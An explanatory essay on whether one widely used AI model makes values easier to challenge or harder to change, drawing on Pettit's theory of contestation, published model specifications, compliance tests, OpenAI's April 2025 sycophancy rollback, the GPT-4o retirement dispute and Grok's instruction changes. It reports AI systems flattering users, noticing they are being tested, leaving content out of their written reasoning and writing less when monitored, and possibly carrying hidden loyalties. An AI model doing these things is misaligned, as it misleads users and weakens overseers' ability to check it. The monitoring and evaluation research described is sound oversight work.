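# Whether one widely used AI model makes values easier to challenge or harder to change

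## What does it mean for one model to judge for many people?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text using patterns learned from a vast body of writing. The public uses these models through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and companies, hospitals and government offices build them into their own services. People use them to draft letters, fix code and get advice. Advice usually reflects values. An answer about a divorce or a debt treats some things as more important than others, even when the ranking is unstated.

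Human advisers also rank goods, but each reaches few people. A doctor with old-fashioned views on pain relief affects only her own patients, while a model that hundreds of millions of people consult brings one set of views to all of them. Some writers think this helps open argument about values, because values are easier to find, dispute and correct when they are in one place. Others think a single source of judgment gives everyone the same outcomes, reduces disagreement and makes its own values hard to change.

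A man in his eighties with failing lungs is in hospital with pneumonia. His doctors could put him on a ventilator, which might give him some more weeks or months, much of that time in hospital. Or they could keep him comfortable and let the illness run its course. He can't speak for himself and never wrote down his wishes, so his daughter asks an AI assistant what the family should do. The medical facts narrow her question but don't settle it, because any answer has to weigh extra time against suffering, and what her father would have chosen against what the family can bear. Suppose a million people in her position ask the same model the same question. If it describes comfort care before the ventilator, some of them will choose differently than if it had described the ventilator first. Even a reply that only tells them to ask their doctor reflects a judgment about who should decide.

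### Where the values come from

The first source is the training text, which includes books, news, web pages and forum threads. Hospital leaflets, memoirs of bereavement and religious tracts express views about dying, and a model that learns to continue such text also learns which views are common in it. The second is post-training, in which the developer shapes the model's behaviour and character. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, or a second model grades answers against written principles, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. If the raters prefer gentle replies to blunt ones, the model learns to reply gently to all the families who use it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) treats both stages as points at which AI systems learn values from human data.

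Written policy partly determines what counts as a better answer. A model specification is a developer's description of how its model should behave; Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Even if such a document never mentions ventilators, a line about respecting the user's autonomy or deferring to professionals still affects what the daughter reads.

Finally, a company that builds a service on someone else's model can add instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. A hospice chain could have the model bring up hospice care early, and an insurer could have it avoid the subject of cost. The same underlying model may therefore give the daughter different answers on different websites, and she can't easily tell which layer slanted the answer she got. The layer matters to anyone who wants to change the answer, because an insurer can rewrite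 its instruction in a minute but nobody can rewrite all the writing about death that the model learned from.

### One model, several models or none

Before chatbots, the million families would have turned to different mixtures of doctors, nurses, relatives and clergy. AI advice displaces this scattered human judgment. Human advice varies with who is on shift, and nobody can inspect or correct it as a whole. It is less varied than it looks, though, because doctors often learn from the same textbooks and families often belong to the same churches.

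Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe two other arrangements, both of which use machines. In a monoculture, all decisions of a certain type run through the same algorithm, while in a polyculture different decisions run through different ones. The terms come from farming, where a field planted with a single species can fail all at once. Hedden and Raghavan rightly warn against treating that comparison as an argument, because much depends on which arrangements are being compared. If models in general give bland advice about death, that is as much an objection to using several models as to using one. An objection to monoculture in particular would be that a single company's mistake can reach every family in the country.

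Actual use in late 2026 lies somewhere between one model and several. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) appeared in August, and the chief executive of Google's parent company repeated that figure in late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These are the companies' own counts, and OpenAI's is weekly while Google's is monthly. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the 900 million monthly Gemini users Google announced in May with an outside estimate of 662 million, which shows how much the counting method matters.

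That estimate comes from Sensor Tower (2026), an analytics firm that applies one method to every app and describes the market as "highly concentrated". The shares below are also its estimates, as reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) and, for the smaller assistants, in 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese account of the same data. The last column comes from a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

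| Assistant (company) | Latest figure from the company | Estimated monthly users, May 2026 | Estimated market share, end of May 2026 | U.S. adults who ever use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.2 billion weekly | 1.1 billion | 46.4% | 44% |
| Gemini (Google) | 1 billion monthly | 662 million | 27.7% | 24% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | none published | 245 million | 10.3% | 6% |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | – | under 5% | 14% |
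| Grok (xAI) | 117 million monthly (March 2026) | – | under 5% | 8% |

The market shares seem to count people with two apps twice. Dividing each estimate of users by the matching share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in all three cases, which suggests that the firm added up the users of every app. Apptopia, another analytics firm, found that one in five AI users now has several apps (Fortune, 2026). Use looks more concentrated when measured by hours than by number of users. The three largest assistants take 89% of all time spent in assistant apps, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, has said that people spend four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the total.

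No single model holds the whole market, and the leader, ChatGPT, has been losing share. It had more than half the market until January 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, reports that AI search was practically one product a year earlier and that the market is now fragmenting as it grows.

Counts of app users can also leave out people who use a model only through another company's software, such as a patient whose hospital runs its enquiry desk on one. This traffic is large. OpenAI says that other firms' software sends and receives more than 15 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute through its models. A company's share, however, overstates the reach of any one model, because the company runs several versions at once and replaces them often. Models from rival companies may also resemble one another more than their brands suggest, in which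 case the number of companies would overstate the number of different opinions.

### What makes a value contestable

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave an influential account of contestation in *Republicanism* (1997). He understood freedom as not living at the mercy of someone else's will. Governments constantly interfere with people by taxing and policing them, and hardly anyone has consented to every law that applies to them. On Pettit's account, this interference stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it can effectively challenge it. *Republican policing from consent to contestation* applies this idea to the police in Britain and the United States. It argues against treating public approval as the main test of good policing and emphasizes whether people can contest officers' discretion over them. The same doubt about consent applies to software, where "consent" often means clicking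 to accept terms the user hasn't read.

Pettit set three conditions. Decisions must rest on considerations that other people can examine and dispute, so that there are grounds for objecting. People must have a channel for raising objections. And there must be a forum that hears each objection on its merits and works out a response.

Suppose the daughter comes to think that the model gave too little weight to her father's faith. To have grounds for objecting, she would need to know that the model does this in general, which she cannot learn from her one conversation. A button for rating the answer is a narrow channel for objecting. A forum would be a body with a duty to consider her objection and give reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Pettit expected the forum to settle complaints, so his third condition already implies some power to change things. For a commercial product, that power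 is safer as a separate requirement, because a company can hold a sincere hearing and then release the same model as before. A value or rule is fully contestable when the people it affects can find grounds to object, have a way to object, get a hearing, and can bring about a change, though each of these conditions can be met in part.

It also matters whether people are contesting one piece of advice or the default behind it. The daughter can type back that her father was devout and would have wanted every possible day, and within seconds she will probably get different advice. Few human institutions reconsider so fast. But her objection doesn't change the default, so the next family with a devout father will start with the same one. Pettit (2024) makes a similar distinction for democracies, between citizens' control over the constitution, through amendment procedures, and their control over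 the government's daily conduct. A model that gives way to every user who pushes back could look highly contestable even if its defaults never changed. The reverse can happen too. If the developer gives faith more weight next spring, the default will change, but too late for this family.

Citizens who dislike a rule can at least vote against the people who made it, but users of a shared model mostly cannot. OpenAI's products have 1.2 billion weekly users, so most of them must live outside the United States, where the company is based. Pettit (2004) faced a related difficulty in *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* when he asked how far his ideal could extend to international institutions, and he only sketched an answer.

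### Entrenchment, lock-in and sameness

A value or rule is entrenched when it is hard to change even though many of the people it affects want it changed. Changing it may require money, retraining staff, rewriting guidelines, or persuading thousands of people to change at the same time. A value that persists because people examined it and still agree with it is not entrenched. It is harder to tell whether a value is entrenched when the model helped produce that agreement.

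Lock-in is the extreme case. Qiu and colleagues use the term for a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade or vanish. Their formal definition requires that the entrenchment be irreversible. Outcome homogenization, by contrast, concerns individuals. It occurs when the same people get the same result from many decision-makers more often than they would by chance.

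Discussions of AI often run these together with monoculture. They can come apart, as some variations on the hospital case show.

Suppose every family in a country consults one model, and its developer responds to complaints by replacing the default advice on ventilators overnight. This is monoculture with very little entrenchment. A value can also be entrenched without a shared algorithm. Suppose ten thousand doctors learned as students to keep treating until the end. Patients object and many of the doctors have private doubts, but each follows what colleagues do, and the practice takes a generation to change.

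Monoculture does not guarantee homogenized outcomes either. Suppose ten hospices rank their applicants with the same model and take turns filling one free bed each. If the father is second on the list, the first hospice turns him away and the second takes him. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about firms that hire in sequence from a common ranking. Conversely, ten hospices with unrelated systems might all reject him because the same insurance rule denies payment to patients without a carer at home. If the insurer drops the rule a month later, the refusals stop, so homogenization need not involve entrenchment.

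Lock-in is a form of entrenchment, but it can occur without uniformity across a population. Qiu and colleagues point out that fitting a model to each user's preferences only shrinks the echo chamber from everybody to a single person. A million families could each become fixed in a different opinion about the ventilator.

### The two arguments

According to the argument for openness, a shared model makes values easier to challenge than they were when they were spread across human advisers. The argument has four premises.

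1. Outsiders can read the values in the model, from published documents or from tests of its behaviour.
2. Someone can correct a value that proves to be mistaken, and the correction holds.
3. The correction reaches everyone who uses the model.
4. The people whom the model affects have a say in what gets corrected.

All of these are necessary. Without the first, nobody has grounds to object. Without the second, objections have no effect, and without the third, a shared model has no advantage over a single doctor who changes her mind. If only the fourth fails, the developer can still correct the values but nobody else can, which falls short of contestability in Pettit's sense. Hedden and Raghavan lend the argument some support from hiring. They suggest that discrimination might be easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm ranks all the candidates, because the outcomes follow directly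 from one ranking. With many algorithms, the outcomes depend on how all the rankings interact and even on the order in which firms hire.

The argument for entrenchment also has four premises.

1. The same people lose everywhere, because every institution they turn to relies on the same judgment.
2. The views of users narrow towards those of the model.
3. Feedback fixes the result: developers train later models on what people wrote and preferred after consulting earlier ones.
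4. Control over the model rests with a few people.

This argument is looser, so some of its parts can hold even if others fail. The premise about losing everywhere describes an injustice that isn't yet entrenched, since the losers might win after the next update. It bears on entrenchment if those who lose everywhere also lose the means to object. The premises about narrowing and feedback work together. Narrowing alone might wear off once people stopped using the model or the developer changed it, but with feedback, the narrowed opinions become material for the next model. If control is also concentrated, even a widespread wish for change would have to pass through a few offices.

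Both arguments rely on the fact that a single change to a shared model takes effect everywhere it is used. Whoever can correct its advice on ventilators for a million families can also make that advice worse, or decline to change it. The arguments differ over who holds that power and whether others can make them use it. Both arguments could also be right at once. A developer could publish its model's values in full and run a fair process for objections, while years of consulting the model left fewer and fewer people with any objection to raise. Much then depends on whether people notice a bad default while they still have other opinions to compare it with, which in turn depends on whether anyone outside the company can tell what the defaults are.

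## Can outsiders read the values in a shared model?

A medical regulator who suspects that a doctor steers poorer families away from the ventilator has no good way to find out. She can compare his past cases, but the poorer patients may also have been sicker. She can ask him, but he may be sincere and still wrong about his motives. She cannot show him the same patient twice with only the family's income changed, because he would remember the first visit.

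With a model she can do that. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in 2020 that people can query an algorithm for bias in ways they cannot query a human being. To test the model that the million families use, she sends it one family's question and records the answer. She then changes a single detail, such as the father's former occupation, and asks again in a new conversation that carries over nothing from the first. Replies vary between runs, so she repeats both versions a few hundred times. If the model puts comfort care first far more often for a retired bricklayer than for a retired judge, the occupation must have made the difference, since nothing else changed. Her finding applies to every family that uses the same version of the model under the same instructions.

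Hedden and Raghavan expect outcomes to be easier to trace under one algorithm than under many, and they use a hiring example to show why. Two firms have one job each, and three people apply. The first firm's algorithm ranks them A, B, C, and the second firm's ranks them A, C, B. If the first firm chooses first, it hires A, the second firm hires C, and B gets no job. If the second firm chooses first, C gets no job instead. Whether B is hired therefore depends on both rankings and on which firm chooses first. If the firms shared one ranking, they would hire the top two people in either order, and anyone asking why the third missed out would have only one list to examine.

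Tracing matters less when a model gives advice, because what one family hears doesn't depend on what another hears. A country with five models needs five audits, but there are no interacting outcomes to separate. Sharing one model therefore saves effort without revealing anything that was hidden before. Querying a model also reveals only the effects of details the tester thinks to vary. She would try income and occupation, but might not think to replace a daughter's question with a son's. She also can't tell whether the developer intended a difference she finds unless she knows what the developer was aiming for.

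### What developers publish

OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it wrote the document mainly for people, not the model, and that a public target for the model's behavior helps them tell a bug from a feature. Its core is a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, companies that build on its models, and users. Neither users nor companies can override a fairly small set of hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Much of the rest consists of defaults that they can change. Hints are enough to change some defaults, such as tone, but changing the defaults for truthfulness and objectivity takes an explicit instruction.

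OpenAI's worked examples show what it considers acceptable in particular cases. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides the plan, and a reply that first raises the ethics of the tobacco trade counts as a violation. Someone who thinks the founder should hear the ethical objection can point to the exact passage they dispute. They could rarely do this with a doctor or lawyer, because few have written down their own policy on such questions.

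In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them most fully. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI treats as the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Harm minimization covers firm safety boundaries and the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Honesty and transparency apply to the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Human agency means that the model should leave people better able to make sense of things, reach their own decisions and carry them out. Under the heading of care, the model should take account of the situation of anyone it affects, respect social and professional norms, and produce dependable work.

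Some of the published principles apply to the daughter's question about her father. The model should approach questions objectively. She can ask it to argue for one side, but it should not do so just because it thinks she would like to hear that side. If she sounds exhausted and the reply favours comfort care for that reason, she can object by citing one of these principles.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks that the October rewrite, if anything, widened the gap. The constitution does contain guidance on conduct. Chan's example, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, is that Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. But while the daughter can ask whether a reply broke a rule, an account of good character requires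 her to ask whether someone of that character would have given this reply to this family, and sensible people will disagree about that.

Microsoft followed with its own rulebook in September, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents but have little independent guidance on how to write them.

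### Detailed rules and good judgment

In March, OpenAI made a good case for specific rules, which it said reduce variation across similar prompts and make behaviour easier for users and researchers to understand. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people couldn't debate where the boundaries lie, and the model's behaviour would end up determining them. Seven months later, the company put more weight on good judgment in situations that instructions don't address and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

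The change is smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The chain of command is fundamentally the same, and OpenAI did not change its red-line principles. His main new criticism is that in many of the examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a reader or the model what to do when considerations conflict. He also observes that few people would object to the five values and that the values often conflict.

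One passage he quotes shows the difficulty. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that risks paternalism, but also asks the model to consider how the user might respond after thinking more deliberately. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it and leave the decision to them. The guidance is clear enough for an email, but it is harder to apply when the daughter asks, at three in the morning, how to make sure the doctors do everything. The model could answer and add one gentle question about what her father would have wanted. It could also describe at length what weeks on a ventilator do to a man in his eighties. Either reply could pass as helping her reflect, but the two would probably lead families to different choices.

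OpenAI has proposed a useful standard for a substantive rule: one reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. The tobacco example meets this standard, but the five values alone do not meet it on whether a reply should describe the ventilator or comfort care first, because two careful readers could choose opposite orders and both cite human agency and care.

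Nobody can write a rule for every family. Where no rule exists, a general value can help readers predict what the model will do, as long as they and the model interpret it the same way. On balance, the move towards judgment probably makes single replies a little harder to predict in hard cases and makes little difference elsewhere. How much harder still needs to be tested, and the compliance scores discussed below all predate the October text.

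### What the documents leave out

A model's specification doesn't describe everything in the product people use. OpenAI lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the things outside the Model Spec that shape what users get. The hidden instructions a hospice chain or an insurer gives the model are also outside it. Chan leaves open whether companies building on a model should publish their own specifications. He thinks these could be more useful than the original developer's, because a developer serving everyone is unlikely to say how the model should handle, for example, a particular legal question.

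Hidden instructions can also cause bad behaviour without any change to the underlying model. In July 2025 an unauthorised change to the instructions given to Grok, xAI's assistant, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. Reading a specification would not have warned anyone about this change. Chan points out that the risk framework xAI published the following month described no measures against such changes.

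The text is incomplete even about the model. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025) that the public version might not contain every detail, and said in March that it does not try to write up every internal policy distinction. The company says that whatever it leaves out is consistent with what it publishes, but readers have to take that on trust. They would be unwise to extend the same trust to behaviour that a developer would be embarrassed to admit. As Chan notes, a developer that had built a secret loyalty into its model would be unlikely to list it, so a model could follow its published specification perfectly and still have a secret loyalty.

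Unstated assumptions are harder to spot than missing facts, because the authors may not notice them either. In the October rewrite, for example, OpenAI removed sections in which it had asked the model to love humanity and to be curious, treating them as style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that these were never matters of style. Calling them style guidance involves a judgment about which qualities count as values and which as manner. Outsiders could see that judgment only because both versions are public and someone compared them.

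### Tests of behaviour

Outsiders can read a specification to learn what the developer intends. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, and in March it gave several reasons. It usually writes the text to fit models up to three months ahead of the current ones. Training can accidentally teach the wrong thing and can never cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere.

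Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. They broke the document into 225 clauses and, with help from models, wrote 596 short test conversations, each with a note on what compliance would mean. One conversation instructs the model to always reply with a single haiku, then has a user ask for three. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a reply as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

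By that last figure, roughly one in eight simple, everyday requests still gets a response that OpenAI does not intend. The prompts contain no tricks, and there are fewer than three per clause. The grader was also the model that scored highest, although the researchers checked its verdicts against hand-labelled replies. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they are not weighted by importance or by how often each situation comes up. A model that fails on haikus but behaves well when someone is dying could get the same total as one that does the reverse.

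Outsiders have run similar tests without a developer's help. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, also using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and did worse on some important points, including avoiding political manipulation and giving regulated advice, which covers medical questions. The five-point gap between the two companies doesn't mean much, but the breakdown by topic gives the people affected something specific to object to.

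Chan worries that audits of this kind could pressure developers to show adherence by writing vaguer specifications or leaving out requirements their models often fail to meet. A model can more easily score well on a general instruction to act with care than on a precise rule about care, so a score might rise because the developer has committed to less.

Compliance tests also start from the developer's own list. *Values in the Wild*, an Anthropic study by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, started from what the company's models did in use. It sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. A model selected the 308,210 (44%) in which the reply depended more on interpretation than on fact. Claude models then labelled the values in each reply, counting as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence it. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations.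 In separate checks, human reviewers judged that the labels fitted 98.8% of the time.

The study identified 3,307 different values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Three quarters of the values, including filial piety and national security, each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. The values varied considerably with context. Healthy boundaries came up disproportionately often in relationship advice, and when users expressed a value such as authenticity, Claude often expressed it too. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations.

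The labels give outsiders plenty of evidence about which considerations appear in a model's replies, but little about how the model ranks them. The label "patient autonomy", for example, could fit both a reply that presses the family to honour an old man's wishes and one that mentions them in passing. One Claude model also labelled the output of other Claude models, so if they all treat some assumption as neutral, it may never get a label.

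Researchers could instead give a model the questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Huang and colleagues doubt that such fixed tests tell us much about real use, because they usually borrow categories made for humans. Shalom Schwartz's well-known scheme has 10 to 19 values, and Milton Rokeach's has 36. Few of the human schemes they examined included analytical values such as logical coherence, yet practical and epistemic values made up more than half of what Claude expressed. A single score also can't show how values change with the task and the user. Before relying on a questionnaire, a tester would want to reword the questions, shuffle the options, and compare the results with the model's free-form advice. If a model picks "respect for tradition" from a list but never mentions the father's faith when advising the daughter, the questionnaire hasn't shown which values guide its advice.

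### Recognised tests and unwritten reasoning

Every behavioural test relies on the model treating the tester as it would treat anyone else, which has become harder to assume. In 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A model can consider this without changing its answer. Still, a tester who sends the same question four hundred times with one word altered isn't behaving much like an ordinary user, and a capable model may notice.

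Outsiders might hope to learn more from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the model mentioned the father's faith there and then disregarded it, the daughter would have firmer grounds for complaint than the reply alone would give her. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gave two reasons why this reasoning could be informative. Models could not do some hard tasks without writing out their steps, and they tended to write them out on easier tasks too. The paper treated the second reason as less robust.

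AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are eroding. One experiment tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without written working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI found separately that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

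Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. In May, AISI had judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked well for the systems at the time, but warned that the techniques depended on features that might not last. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

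AISI is worried about autonomous agents that misbehave, so applying its results to values takes a further step. Advising a family doesn't take forty minutes of calculation. On questions like the daughter's, the model tended to write out its reasoning but never needed to. A reader who found no mention of religion in that text therefore already couldn't safely conclude that religion had played no part. The new results make this weakness worse and leave outsiders more dependent on comparing large numbers of replies.

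### Wide use and publication

These methods don't require a model to be widely used. OpenAI could publish a specification for a model with a hundred users, and Guo and Wolfe's 596 prompts would run on it just as well. A tester can put the same question to a model twice because the model is software. Replacing a doctor with a model therefore lets a regulator examine values the doctor could have kept secret, even if every hospital uses a different model.

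An audit is worth more when a model is widely used. Testing a model takes about the same work whether it advises a hundred families or a million, but a single finding about the more popular model gives a million families grounds to object. Journalists, academics and regulators have limited time and will spend it where most people are affected. A popular model also has more users who may find a fault that no tester thought to look for. However, Chan cautions that some faults are hard to notice during a conversation, since people who have been manipulated may not realise it.

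A widely used model also generates evidence that outsiders cannot examine. Huang and colleagues drew on 700,000 conversations from a single week, which only a heavily used assistant could have supplied. Anthropic holds those conversations. It released the list of values and how often each one occurred, which is more than it had to do, but outsiders cannot relabel the underlying replies. As more companies build on a model and more users switch on memory, testers can also learn less about what any particular family sees from a conversation without customization or memory.

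The law makes some disclosure less voluntary. Chan explains that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office. This lets a regulator read them but doesn't give the public access.

The daughter can find out that the model was supposed to be objective and to support her family's own choice. With help from a university or a newspaper, she could also find out whether mentioning a father's faith changes the usual reply. That is enough for a serious objection. She is unlikely to find out why the reply changes, or what the hospital's website added to her question before the model received it. What she can learn depends mostly on whether the developer publishes its intentions and lets outsiders test the model, and it could stop doing either without the model becoming less popular.

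## Who can correct a shared model, and does the correction hold?

Suppose a university's tests show that the model gives devout families worse advice than other families. The finding doesn't help the devout families until somebody changes the model. Its developer can change it for everyone at once, and OpenAI did something similar over a few days in 2025.

### The flattering update of April 2025

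On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For example, it might have told a daughter who wrote that the doctors were giving up on her father that she was right to be furious. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time.

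The fault arose in post-training, when OpenAI scores a model's answers in several ways. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this score and some other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, which didn't measure flattery, and the few users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision.

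By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. Late that night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT's model receives, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It did this without an order from a court or regulator. OpenAI credits its own monitoring, including feedback from users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) also describes outside pressure from users, AI experts and former executives who complained.

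This is good evidence for the second and third premises of the argument for openness. Persuading thousands of doctors to stop flattering their patients would take years, and nobody could confirm that they had all stopped. The critics could also cite a published standard, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI's correction proves only so much, however, because the company restored an old version and did not have to repair the new one. That works only when an earlier version lacks the fault. If every version of a model has described comfort care before the ventilator, because the training text usually does, the developer has no earlier version that would fix the problem.

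Not everyone accepts that the restored model was sound. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively flattering and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese list of incidents that cites the Associated Press. If the plaintiffs are right, the rollback reduced the fault but did not remove it.

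The thumbs buttons also give reason to doubt that a channel for objections makes a model easier to challenge. Millions of users rated answers with those buttons, and their combined votes probably helped cause the problem. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, but not why they liked it or what they think of it a month later.

### The dispute over retiring GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many of them were furious, and the company brought the old model back as an option. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI did so within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers.

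Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Lai argues that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a protest about rights. The data show only that language about lost choice and language about rights tended to appear together, and the posts came from 381 accounts.

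People who selected the restored model did not always get answers from it. In late September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, treats this as part of the same dispute. The daughter's question about her father could well have triggered such a switch. OpenAI may have had good reasons to send distressed people to a more careful model, but her advice would then have come from a model she had not chosen.

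On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, partly in response to the August complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* puts that at roughly 800,000 people. The percentage somewhat understates demand, since by then only paying customers could select the model. OpenAI retired it on 13 February as planned.

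Protest was heaviest around that date but did not stop GPT-4o's retirement. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort them by content. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an established relationship, 29% cited users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. The accounts belonged to committed campaigners, who posted about ten times each on average, so their views don't show what most of the 800,000 thought.

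量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the campaign was still going in October, when one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that other people could run it. He did not ask for the training data or methods.

OpenAI was probably entitled to refuse. Running an old model costs money, and the company had listed less unhealthy emotional reliance than with GPT-4o among GPT-5's improvements. The warmth that the campaigners valued overlapped with what the company and its critics considered a fault, and a single default cannot satisfy both groups. But the campaigners had no forum of the kind Pettit describes. The company whose decision they were disputing gave them an explanation, and they had nobody else to appeal to. They had succeeded in August because OpenAI chose to listen to paying customers.

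### Grok and its owner's preferences

The methods OpenAI used to remove flattery work equally well for other purposes. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, reversed it, and began publishing the instructions. Grok's antisemitic replies that July also stopped after xAI changed its instructions to the model.

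Other changes that summer reflected the views of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. When a user asked Grok in July to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it named misinformation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. The New York Times reported this exchange in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) and tested successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

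Musk could therefore change a particular answer overnight, but his company had less precise control over Grok's politics as a whole, and it had little reason to want the leftward movement. Even imprecise control matters to users, because someone who asked Grok about taxes in May and again in July could get a different slant without asking for one. People who preferred the earlier answers had no more power to restore them than GPT-4o's admirers had.

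### Governments as customers and regulators

Koenig and Rone (2026), in *From tech wars to tech culture wars*, describe governments and businesses deliberately shaping the values of AI systems. A government can do this through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not promote.

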